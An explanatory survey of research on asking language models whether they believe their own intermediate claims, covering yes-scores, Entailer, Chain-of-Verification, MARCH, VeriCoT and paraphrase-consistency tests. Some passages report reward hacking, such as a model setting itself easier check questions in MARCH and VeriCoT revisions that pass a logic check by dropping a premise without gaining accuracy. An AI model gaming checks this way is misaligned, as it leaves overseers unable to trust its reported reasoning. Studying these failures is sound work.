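# Asking a language model whether it believes its own intermediate claims

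## What does it mean to ask a language model whether it believes something?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question and write out reasons for the answer, sentence by sentence. Self-querying means giving one of those sentences back to the same model, asking a question about it (usually "Is this true?"), and treating the yes or no as evidence of what the model believes. Researchers need a check like this because models also write reasons for conclusions that are plainly false.

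In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) turned the wrong options from 1,313 multiple-choice science questions into statements and had an early version of their question-answering system write a short proof of each one. Given the statement that a rabbit has six legs, the model wrote the premises "A rabbit is an animal" and "Animals have six legs" as intermediate claims to support it. The researchers had trained this version only on good proofs, and its task was to support whatever statement it received. The second premise fills a gap in the proof, so its presence is weak evidence that the model holds any view about how many legs animals have.

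To get better evidence, Tafjord and colleagues asked the model about each premise separately. They used a deliberately simple operational definition, under which a model believes X if it answers "yes" when asked "Is X true?". Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues used the same definition in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023). Both teams preferred the word "belief" to "knowledge" because a model's opinions may be wrong.

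### From a question to a score

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of computations called layers then updates each list, partly with information from earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

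A yes/no question works the same way. After "Is it true that animals have six legs?" the model assigns some probability to "yes", some to "no" and the rest to other continuations. The user sees only the token the program picks, but anyone with access to the probabilities can calculate a yes-score, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes".

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, worked out how to read it. The bare probability of "yes" is too low a figure. A model can also agree with "yeah" or "indeed", and some of the probability goes to replies that take no side, such as a refusal to discuss the matter. So they add up every form of assent and every form of dissent, and define the strength of a model's belief in a claim *p* as

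strength(*p*) = assent(*p*) / (assent(*p*) + dissent(*p*)).

Counting only "yes" and "no" is often enough in practice. If a model gives a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.15 to "no" and 0.25 to everything else, its yes-score is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. The formula doesn't force the scores for a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so a model can lean towards "yes" on both. Hofweber and colleagues would treat that as a failure of the model's rationality, not a flaw in the measure.

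The yes-score is called P(True) when the claim is an answer the model itself proposed. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) defines it as the probability of the token "True" given the question, the model's response and a prompt to judge that response.

Someone without access to the probabilities could ask the question a hundred times and count the yeses. If the model answers at once, and the program draws each token in proportion to its probability, the count is a noisy estimate of the yes-score, so a score of 0.80 would give about 80 yeses. (A program that always picks the most likely token would return "yes" every time, whether the score was 0.80 or 0.51.) If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the count also reflects differences in the reasoning, which may lead to a different conclusion in each run. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*,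 had two models reason several times about the same case and then drew several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates. A score taken after written reasoning therefore depends partly on the particular reasoning the model wrote in that run.

A third method is to ask the model for a number, such as "70%". This stated probability is also generated text and may not match the yes-score. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared several measures on the same conversations. When a user repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell, the probability of the words of its answer often rose, and P(True) barely moved. Tran concludes that the measures cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. The P(True) figures come from one small model and 200 questions,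 so larger models may show a different pattern. Still, a report of "the model's confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

Researchers often judge such scores by calibration and AUC. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% are right. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Halving every score would ruin the calibration of a good measure but leave its AUC unchanged. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that both calibration and AUC are sensitive to the preceding text. They took fixed answers from five open models and measured the probability of the answers' words after different prompts. After a bare question, the average probability was 0.149 and the AUC was 0.568. After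 the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average was 0.732 and the AUC was 0.757. These are not yes-scores, but a yes-score is also a next-token probability, so there is no reason to expect it to be unaffected by the preceding text.

### Fresh and shared contexts

A bare model has no memory apart from what training has left in its parameters. Anything else that affects its answer must be in the context, which is the text it is given. A self-query in a fresh context is a new conversation containing only the question. In a shared context, the question follows the model's original answer, including all the reasons it gave.

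In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 10733 is a prime number. It answered no, and explained that the number factors into 3 × 3577. In a new session they asked whether 10733 is divisible by 3, and it correctly answered no. Over three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that both models committed to yes or no with the first word in over 95% of cases and then wrote whatever would support it. The researchers only went back to explanations that contained an error, so a model with a habit of answering "no" would also have scored well. Still, the test shows that these 2023 models wrote claims that they would not assent to in a new session.

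The old conversation matters so much partly because it presents the claim as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, placing the identically worded answer in either the model's turn or the user's. P(True) averaged 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, ranging from 7 to 31 points across models, and stated percentages were 18.1 points higher. Calibration was also worse. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, report a similar bias towards the model's own earlier choice in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

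This effect persists in a new chat if the prompt mentions who wrote the claim. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their answer. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when told that the argument came from their own earlier session. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral judgments, the effect depended on the word "your" and was much weaker in newer models. The cleanest way to ask a model about its own claim is therefore to present the claim in a new conversation without saying who wrote it.

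Asking in a fresh context also has drawbacks. A claim such as "it would melt at that temperature" makes no sense alone, so someone has to rewrite it first. For a test about routes between cities, Zhang and colleagues had to supply the list of flights again. A fresh context also doesn't correct what a model has learned wrong. Tran collected 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice in a row, and asking them in a new chat corrected none of the answers. That is a failure for someone who wants the truth, but a method for finding out what the model believes should reveal stable wrong answers.

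### What counts as believing

Answering "yes" to a single question is a weak standard for belief, as Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge. They mention stricter standards that also require the model to answer "yes" to paraphrases of the claim and to its implications. In an example from *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), a model that believes a viper is a vertebrate should also agree that vipers are vertebrates and that a viper has a brain. The small models of that time often failed such tests, with consistency under paraphrase below 70%. However, people hold many beliefs whose consequences they have never worked out, and Hase and colleagues point out that strict definitions exclude beliefs that real people hold.

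On most older philosophical accounts, assent is only one sign of belief among several. On the dispositional view, to believe *p* is to be disposed to act as if *p* were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists the disposition to assent alongside others, such as showing surprise when *p* turns out false and relying on *p* in one's plans. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is the bridge closed?" and then plans a route over the bridge. It believes the bridge is closed in the operational sense, but on the dispositional view this is at best a doubtful case of belief.

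One well-known difficulty with this view is that a belief produces no particular behaviour by itself. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to AI agents, therefore includes desires in the definition. Someone believes *p* if they are inclined to do what would get them what they want in a world where *p* and their other beliefs are true. This helps only if one can say what a language model desires. Another difficulty is that people can conceal what they think, like the encyclopedia's Muscovite who in 1937 privately condemns Stalin's purges. Hofweber and colleagues similarly concede that their score captures "revealed belief" and will not work for a model that has learned to lie.

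Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with them predicts its behaviour well enough. No fact about its internals could overturn that. Smolin and Wilder turned this into a test. They gave a model 16 different requests about each of several hundred cases, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, and checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the rest. This worked for the most capable models, but much less well for weak ones. On this view, a model's "yes" when asked whether it believes a claim is one piece of evidence among many about whether it does.

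Other philosophers hold a representational view, on which a believer has an internal representation of *p* that plays the right role in its thinking. Herrmann and Levinstein favour this approach for language models because the behavioural evidence is so limited. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work for a model, which cannot collect winnings. Researchers can, however, inspect a model's hidden states. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from the hidden states without access to the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. They count a representation as belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent and uniform across topics, and the model uses it in deciding what to write. A "yes" from the model does not by itself show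 that the last condition is met.

Hofweber and colleagues question whether any of these accounts applies to a model trained only to predict text. They argue that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. On their view, such a model's internal states serve to predict text, so a false representation that improves prediction is not defective and therefore not a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a related worry that tracking the truth can be a means to some other goal. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and still produced creatures that track the truth. This does not quite meet the objection, because Hofweber and colleagues already allow that a model trained only to predict text might represent the world accurately. They also think further training that rewards truthfulness can give a model's states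 the aim of being true, which belief requires. The chat models that people usually question have had roughly this kind of training, so the dispute is less pressing for them.

### Four questions about the same sentence

When a model gives a claim as a reason, people ask whether the claim is true, whether the model believes it, whether the conclusion follows from it, and whether the answer depended on it. Even a settled account of belief would answer only the second question.

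The rabbit proof shows that whether a claim is true, whether the model believes it, whether it entails the conclusion, and whether the conclusion depended on it are separate questions. "Animals have six legs" is false, and a zoologist can establish this without consulting a model. To learn whether the model believes it, someone has to question the model or examine it in some other way. The conclusion follows from the premises, because if animals have six legs and a rabbit is an animal, then a rabbit has six legs. This relation is called entailment, and it holds whether or not the premises are true. But the conclusion cannot have depended on the premises, because the researchers supplied it before the model started writing the proof.

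The answers can combine in almost any way. GPT-4's factorization of 10733 was false, and the model rejected it in a fresh context, but it still entailed that the number is not prime. GPT-4 gave the factorization after the "No" it was supposed to justify, so the written factorization cannot have produced that answer. A model can also believe false claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models through training, and the most plausible of these resembled genuine knowledge when tested with truth probes.

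The field's vocabulary adds to the confusion. Tafjord and colleagues call a chain of reasoning "faithful" if the answer follows from it and "truthful" if the model believes its steps, so a chain can be "truthful" even if every step is false. Elsewhere, "faithful" reasoning usually means reasoning that the final answer actually depended on, and a model answering "yes" to each premise is not evidence of that.

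## How does a system check the premises of its own reasoning?

The six-legged rabbit came from an early version of a system called Entailer. That version wrote premises without checking them, and Tafjord and colleagues added a check to the finished one. Entailer now writes a proof for each possible answer, queries itself about every premise, and discards any proof with a premise it does not accept. As far as its developers knew in 2022, no earlier system had produced multi-step reasoning that both led to its answer and consisted of claims the model accepted when asked.

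### How Entailer builds a proof

Entailer uses a single model, T5-11B, trained to do three jobs. Given a statement, the model can write premises that would support it. It can also give the statement a direct score, which is its yes-score for the statement alone. Finally, it can score an inference by estimating how likely the premises are to entail the conclusion. For "A paperclip is made of metal", the model wrote the premises "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". It gave the first premise a direct score of 0.995 and the inference a score of 0.998.

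To answer a multiple-choice question, Entailer goes through six steps:

1. It turns each possible answer into a statement. "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow" becomes "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow".
2. It generates several sets of premises for each statement, including the false statements. The most accurate configuration generated six sets.
3. It queries itself about every premise and every inference, and discards a set if any of these scores is below 0.5.
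4. It multiplies the scores within each remaining set and keeps the set with the highest product.
5. It looks for a proof of each premise in that set, and keeps the new proof only if it scores higher than the premise's direct score. The most accurate configuration allowed up to three levels of proof.
6. It returns the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

For a statement *H* with premises *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is

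proof score(*H*) = score(*p*₁) × … × score(*p*ₙ) × entailment score(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ → *H*),

where the score of a premise is its direct score or its own proof score, whichever is higher. No proof can score higher than its inference, because the other factors are at most 1. Entailer uses this fact to save time. If the inference behind a possible proof of a premise scores no higher than the premise's direct score, the system does not pursue that proof.

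The query about a premise omits the statement the premise is meant to support, so it is close to a self-query in a fresh context. Earlier proof-writing systems typically stopped when they reached facts supplied by a person. Entailer stops when it reaches claims that it already scores highly and cannot support any better. Its proofs therefore depend on the model's own scores, so a false claim that the model scores highly can end up supporting a proof.

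### One good proof and one doubtful premise

Entailer was unsure whether "A suit of armor conducts electricity" is true, but it was confident that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the statement has a direct score of 0.60, the two premises have scores of 0.98 and 0.97, and the inference has a score of 0.95. The proof score is

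0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

The proof scores higher than the direct judgment, so the system has replaced one uncertain judgment with three that are more confident. This works best for questions whose answers the model must derive from facts it has learned. It does little for a fact the model has memorized, such as that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System.

Now suppose the model gives "Metals conduct electricity" a score of only 0.55. The proof score falls to 0.98 × 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.51, which is lower than the direct score of 0.60. If the armor statement were a premise in a larger proof, Entailer would drop this proof and use the direct score. For possible answers, it always uses the proof score, so that every answer comes with a proof. The armor answer would therefore score 0.51 and rank below another answer with a proof score of 0.55.

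A proof of the doubtful premise could rescue the argument. If it raised the premise's score from 0.55 to 0.90, the score for the whole proof would rise to about 0.84. But if the premise had started at 0.45, Entailer would have discarded the set of premises at step 3, before looking for any further support. The search can therefore strengthen only premises that the model already rates as more likely true than false.

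### What multiplying the scores assumes

Multiplying the scores gives the correct probability that all the premises are true if each score is a well-calibrated probability and the premises are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change the probability of the others. Premises in the same argument are often related. If two premises each have a probability of 0.70, the probability that both are true could be anything from 0.40 to 0.70, and the product is 0.49. Independence matters less when the scores are high. For the armor premises, at 0.98 and 0.97, the possible range is only 0.95 to 0.97.

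Even with perfectly accurate scores, the product only estimates the probability that one argument works. The conclusion may be true for some other reason, so a low proof score is not evidence against it. Multiplication also penalizes length. Ten premises at 0.95 give a product of 0.60, so a careful proof that spells out its assumptions can score lower than a short one that leaves them unstated. Taking the best of six proofs biases the score upward, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

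*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called ARES. It goes through a chain of reasoning in order and scores how well each claim follows from the earlier ones. Before scoring a claim, it randomly selects which earlier claims to include, each with a probability equal to its own score. It repeats this many times and averages the results. About 300 repetitions are enough to estimate every score in a ten-step chain to within 0.1, with 95% probability.

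Suppose a conclusion follows with probability 0.95 if a doubtful premise is included and 0.90 if it is left out. If the premise has a score of 0.55, ARES scores the conclusion at 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.90, or about 0.93. Multiplying the premise's score by the inference score gives 0.52, even though the conclusion barely depends on the premise. If the probability without the premise were only 0.10, ARES would give 0.57, close to the 0.52 from multiplication.

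On very long synthetic chains, ARES reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, of 90.3%. This was 27.6 points better than the alternatives. The advantage did not carry over to PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning errors, where a single prompt asking a model to judge the entire chain did about as well as ARES with GPT-4o-mini and better with Qwen3-4B. ARES also takes the probabilities of the starting facts as given. It can find a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, but someone still has to decide whether they are credible.

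### How well Entailer worked

Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways for Entailer to choose an answer, by the answer's proof or by the highest direct score. On 500 questions from OBQA, a set of science questions, both methods were right 75.2% of the time. On 557 questions from QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another, choosing by proof was right 75.4% of the time and choosing by direct score 74.1%, which is not a significant difference. Entailer could therefore supply a checked proof without significantly changing its accuracy. The accuracy figures themselves are dated. Even in 2022, a much larger model, PaLM-540B, had reached 91.0% on OBQA with worked examples in its prompt.

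Six annotators then assessed one-step proofs of 100 correct answers. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of cases, against 34% for explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system. They marked about 90% of the premises as correct and only one as wrong. Nearly all the others were too vague to judge, like "Claws are used for cracking open shells". The sample is favourable because it excludes proofs of wrong answers, which are more likely to contain false premises. The 90% figure also doesn't show how many true premises the model rejected.

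An analysis of failures gives a less flattering picture. The researchers classified the 51 OBQA questions that Entailer got wrong by proof although the direct score picked the right answer:

| Cause | Share of the 51 failures |
|---|---|
| The model accepted a false premise | 33% |
| The question was ambiguous or had several valid answers | 20% |
| A premise nearly repeated the conclusion | 20% |
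| The conclusion plainly did not follow | 10% |
| The proof reasoned backwards, from an effect to one possible cause | 9% |
| A general rule did not hold in the particular case | 8% |

In one of the false-premise cases, the model accepted that a shortage of water forces plants to grow closer together. Self-querying cannot catch an error that the model believes. It is no better at catching a premise that repeats the conclusion, because a model that wrongly accepts the conclusion will probably accept the same claim in other words, and the inference is valid. The strawberry proof in the last category is harder to fault, since seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a kind of fruit, but a strawberry's seeds are on the outside.

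Checking was also slow. On a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, a four-option question took about 80 seconds with one-step proofs and about 360 seconds with proofs of up to three levels. The system spent most of that time generating and scoring proofs that it then threw away.

### Whose opinion does the score report?

Tafjord and colleagues trained Entailer to score premises, though they describe its proofs as a window into the model's beliefs. An early version had learned from EntailmentBank, a collection of science proofs that contained no false premises. To get some, the researchers paid crowdworkers to mark each premise in that version's bad proofs as true, false or unsure. At least three people judged each premise, and they could look things up online. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting 7,013 labelled premises and about 9,000 true premises from EntailmentBank.

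The score is therefore partly a prediction of what a crowdworker would say about a short scientific statement. This makes no difference under the operational definition, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model had learned from its original training text. If that text had left the model with a popular misconception, the labels might have corrected it or only taught the model which answer people expect.

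The original claim has a reasonable defence. The test questions came from datasets that the researchers had not used in training, and 16,000 labels cannot cover all of elementary science, so a model that correctly scores a new statement about armor or acorns must draw largely on what it learned earlier. On this view, the labels mostly taught the model how to express an opinion in the required format. Its mistake about desert plants fits this account, since a crowdworker is unlikely to have taught it that.

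The model could also have learned a shortcut. An earlier model wrote every false premise in the training data, whereas over half the true ones came from a curated collection of science facts. The model could therefore do fairly well by marking sentences as true when they read like a textbook. One way to check would be to give it the same statements before and after this training. Where the verdict changed, the later verdict would be poor evidence of what the model believed beforehand.

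A newer system shows how much a score's meaning can depend on the labels. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, added a small set of trainable parameters to a model and used them to score each step of its reasoning as it wrote. The score compares the probabilities of a plus and a minus token, so it is computed much like a yes-score. But the labels were based on how often the model went on to solve the problem, not on whether the step was true. The researchers had the model finish each problem many times from different points in its reasoning, and labelled a step as bad if it was the first after which the success rate had clearly dropped below a set fraction of its initial value.

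Rejecting low-scoring steps raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on five sets of competition mathematics problems from 54.5% to 64.6%. Rejecting steps at random left it at 54.5%, so the scorer had learned something useful. But the plus token is a signal to continue from a step, not evidence that the model believes it. A true statement that leads the model into a dead end could get a low score, and a false one from which it usually recovers could get a high score.

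### Asking a general-purpose model

Most later systems prompt a general-purpose model instead of training a special scorer. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses the prompt closest to Entailer's original question, giving a model a claim and asking for one word, "true" or "false". The claims are presuppositions, which a user's question takes for granted, rather than the model's own premises. The main finding is that weak checking of presuppositions made the answers to ordinary questions worse, which is a risk for any system of this kind.

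*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step method developed in 2023 with Llama 65B. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York may include Hillary Clinton in its list. When it then answers the open question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the answer, Chicago, conflicts with the draft.

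An open question doesn't produce a yes-score, so the system has to infer from the new answer whether the model would still give the old one. The advantage of an open question is that it contains no claim for the model to agree with. On 55 questions asking for lists, the final answers had a precision (the share of listed items that were correct) of 0.22 when the model wrote open questions and 0.19 when it wrote yes/no questions. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, but the wording of a self-query has larger effects elsewhere.

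Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied what the prompt contained when the model answered the test questions. The joint version included the draft. The two-step version put all the questions in a new prompt without the draft, and the factored version gave each question its own prompt. On 56 questions about people born in particular cities, precision was 0.17 for the original lists, 0.29 with the joint version, 0.36 with the two-step version and 0.32 with the factored version. Leaving out the draft helped, which fits the other evidence that models tend to repeat claims already in the conversation. Giving each question a separate prompt made no consistent difference.

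The researchers also report that only about 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, whereas the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. This gap is weaker evidence that the model disbelieved its own lists than it may appear, because recalling people who were born in Boston is a different task from recalling where a named person was born, and probably a harder one. The lower figure may reflect that difficulty as much as any conflict between what the model wrote and what it believed.

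*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation for answers that a model writes from a set of documents. One model plays three roles. As solver it writes the answer, as proposer it turns the answer into questions with short replies, and as checker it answers those questions from the documents without seeing what the solver wrote. Li and colleagues argue that a checker that can see the answer tends to judge whether the answer is coherent instead of whether the documents support it. The check therefore concerns what the documents contain, and a model could pass it while giving a low yes-score to a claim that the documents make.

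### Translating the reasoning into logic

A model's judgment that a conclusion follows can be wrong too, as Entailer's failures show. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic program, Z3, for this part of the check. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, translates each step of a chain of reasoning into a formula. Z3 then determines whether the formula follows from what the chain has already established, contradicts it, or does neither. If it does neither, the language model looks for additional premises that would support the step, in the source text or in common sense.

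In VeriCoT's worked example, a rule grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. The model reasons that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. This isn't in the question, so VeriCoT adds the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The step then follows, and a reader can see which assumption it needed.

Z3 cannot tell whether a premise is true, so it would accept "the sky is purple" if that filled a gap in the reasoning. VeriCoT therefore has an optional check in which a language model judges each added premise. For a premise from a document, the judge sees the document and decides whether the premise can be attributed to it. For a commonsense premise, the judge sees the context and the step the premise supports, and decides whether the premise is acceptable. Only the commonsense question resembles asking a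 model about its own beliefs, and the model answers it in a shared context, where it might accept a premise partly because the argument depends on it. The judge accepted between 84% and 93% of commonsense premises across three datasets, but these are a language model's verdicts and do not establish that the premises were true.

*VeryTrace* (2026) divides the work in a similar way but still uses a language model to judge deductions. A program recalculates any arithmetic. For a deduction, the model receives the listed premises, the conclusion and the name of the rule said to connect them, and checks whether the conclusion follows by that rule. For an assumption, it checks only whether the assumption is consistent with the problem. This is a much lower standard than belief, because a claim can be consistent with a problem and still be false.

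### What happens to a rejected premise

Entailer discards a whole set of premises if any one of them scores below 0.5, and uses another set if one has survived. No one edits the rejected claim or tells the model what was wrong with it. The system of Xiong and colleagues also discards a rejected step, but the model then writes a new one from the same point. The model gets up to eight attempts at each position, and the system can reject at most twelve steps per problem. If all eight attempts fail, the model continues from the one with the highest score, so a finished solution may include steps that the scorer rejected.

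In Chain-of-Verification, the model receives its draft together with the test questions and answers, and writes a new version in which it can correct, delete or keep each claim. In the best version for the questions about birthplaces, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the second reduction relatively small, though it is about a third of the correct names. For short biographies, adding a prompt that had the model explicitly compare each new answer with the draft improved the factual accuracy score from 63.7 to 71.4, so finding an inconsistency and acting on it seem to be separate problems.

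MARCH uses the check during training. If any of the checker's answers differs from the solver's, the whole response gets a penalty. This all-or-nothing rule worked better than a penalty proportional to the number of errors. Averaged over four tests, training raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were consistent with their sources from 55% to 75%. The same model plays every role, so it could in principle also avoid penalties by asking itself easier questions. Li and colleagues discuss this kind of reward hacking as a risk.

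Systems differ in how they treat the steps that follow a rejected one. *BiVerify* (2026), a system for mathematics, checks the main claims in order. Once one fails, it no longer treats the later ones as reliably supported, and it uses the failed claim and the evidence against it to guide a correction. ARES leaves out the unsupported claim and judges whether later steps can stand without it. VeriCoT is more lenient. It sets aside a step that contradicts earlier ones or that it cannot translate, but according to the published algorithm, it adds a step that merely lacks support to the established statements. That step can then help later ones pass, although the chain as a whole still fails.

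After a failure, VeriCoT gives the model a list of the errors and asks it to revise its reasoning. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *VeriCoT* (2025), a model solving a puzzle about animals wrote that the mouse eats the tiger "and no other eating relationships exist". The text did not support the second claim, so the revision dropped it and reached the same conclusion. The conclusion had not depended on that claim, so removing it improved only the written argument.

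In a more troubling example, the model had argued that certain channels in cell membranes can deliver drugs because large molecules pass through them. VeriCoT found a contradiction because the text limited these channels to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and the system had added the premise that large therapeutic molecules weigh more than that. In its revision, the model kept the limit and wrote that large molecules pass through Cx43, which it described as a channel of the same type. The conflict seems to remain, yet the revision passed. Z3 can only find contradictions among premises that the language model has written down, so leaving out the premise about weight would be enough to hide this one.

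The overall results suggest a similar concern. Feng and colleagues' revision process made the model much better at writing reasoning that passes the check, but hardly any better at answering the questions. Before revision, 45% of chains passed on logic puzzles, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on tax law. The chains that passed reached the right answer more often than average (94% against 76% on the puzzles, 84% against 81% on biomedicine and 87% against 80% on tax law). After revision with all the feedback, including the judge's verdicts, the pass rates rose to 61%, 37% and 23%. But accuracy over all the questions went from 75.8% to 73.7% on the puzzles, from 81.4% to 80.5% on biomedicine and from 80.0% to 81.0% on tax law.

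## How much does the answer depend on the wording of the question?

Entailer discards a premise if its yes-score is below 0.5. If a premise scores 0.55 under one wording of the question and 0.45 under another, whether the proof is kept depends on the wording. Anyone who treats a yes-score as a measure of belief therefore needs to know how much it changes when the question is asked differently. Researchers test this by rewording the question, asking the opposite question, and changing the required answer format.

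### Asking the same question in other words

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early benchmark for testing whether a model's answer changes when the prompt is reworded. The tested models filled in blanks instead of answering questions, so each test item is a sentence with a missing word, such as "Homeland premiered on ___". A consistent model should name the same television network for "Homeland originally aired on ___".

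The researchers put most of their effort into the paraphrases. They started with one sentence pattern for each of 38 relations, such as that between a person and their birthplace. They added the correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, found more by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and wrote others themselves. Two more experts corrected the list and dropped any pattern they could not agree on, which left 328. Graduate students then judged a sample of pattern pairs and agreed with the researchers on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the control pairs, which differed in meaning.

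ParaRel scores a model's consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that get matching answers. If a model answers "yes" to four wordings of a question and "no" to a fifth, six of the ten pairs match and the score is 60%. A stricter measure gives credit only if the model answers every wording correctly. BERT-large scored 61.1% on pairs. It completed 48.1% of the facts correctly with the original wording, but only 29.5% with every wording.

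These percentages should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. A model that answers yes/no questions by flipping a coin will agree with itself on half of all pairs, so 60% would be a poor result for a self-query. BERT-large was choosing among many possible answers, so its 61.1% is more impressive. Counting matches also ignores how far apart the scores are. Yes-scores of 0.95 and 0.55 count as agreement, while 0.52 and 0.48 count as disagreement, so it is often better to compare the scores themselves.

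A model may say "yes" to one wording and "no" to another because it has no settled view of the claim. In that case, its answer would probably also vary if someone asked again with the same wording. Or the paraphrase may have changed the meaning. A bridge can be closed to cars but open to pedestrians, so "Is the bridge closed?" and "Is it impossible to cross the bridge?" may have different correct answers. A third possibility is that the model is reacting to a feature of the wording unrelated to the claim. A sign of this is that the same change of wording moves the answers to many unrelated questions in the same direction.

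ParaRel offers some evidence that unsettled answers are part of the explanation. For facts that BERT-large got right with at least one wording, its answers matched in 65.2% of pairs of wordings. For facts it never got right, they matched in 48.1%. But even in the first group, changing the wording changed the answer in about a third of pairs.

Newer tests often have a language model write the paraphrases, which makes it harder to rule out changes in meaning. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), for example, instructs the model to keep the same truth conditions, add no sub-questions and leave the name of the answer unchanged, but these instructions don't guarantee that the paraphrases meet those conditions.

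In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that make other models answer incorrectly. A paraphrase earned a full reward if DeepSeek-V3 judged it equivalent to the original question and the answering model got it wrong after getting the original right. On a set of simple factual questions, 9.9% of GPT-5's correct answers became wrong with one paraphrase, and 26.0% became wrong with at least one of five. For Qwen2.5-3B, which had supplied the feedback during training, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%.

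Ordinary paraphrases should do less damage than these, which came from a deliberate search for difficult ones. The search can also easily earn its reward with a paraphrase that changes the meaning in a way the judge fails to detect. Yu and colleagues report further analyses that suggest this doesn't explain their results. Still, the results of this kind of search depend more on the judge as the search becomes more effective.

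### Stable answers can be wrong

Many researchers use stability as a sign that an answer is correct. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared several ways of doing this. Their own measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, leaves the question alone and puts a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for instance, the prompt may remark that artists can release an EP in any year of their career. The researchers collected 30 answers without such sentences and 30 with them, and calculated

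C3 = 1 − *D*(answers to the original question, answers with added context),

where *D* measures the distance between the two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table compares C3 with agreement among repeated answers to an identical prompt, agreement across paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence. It gives each measure's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models.

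| Test | C3 | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
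| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |

Stated confidence was nearly useless for this purpose. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repeating the same prompt on all six tests, although it takes more work. Wu and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases, which a language model wrote, sometimes changed the question. Adding a sentence carries less of that risk because the question stays the same.

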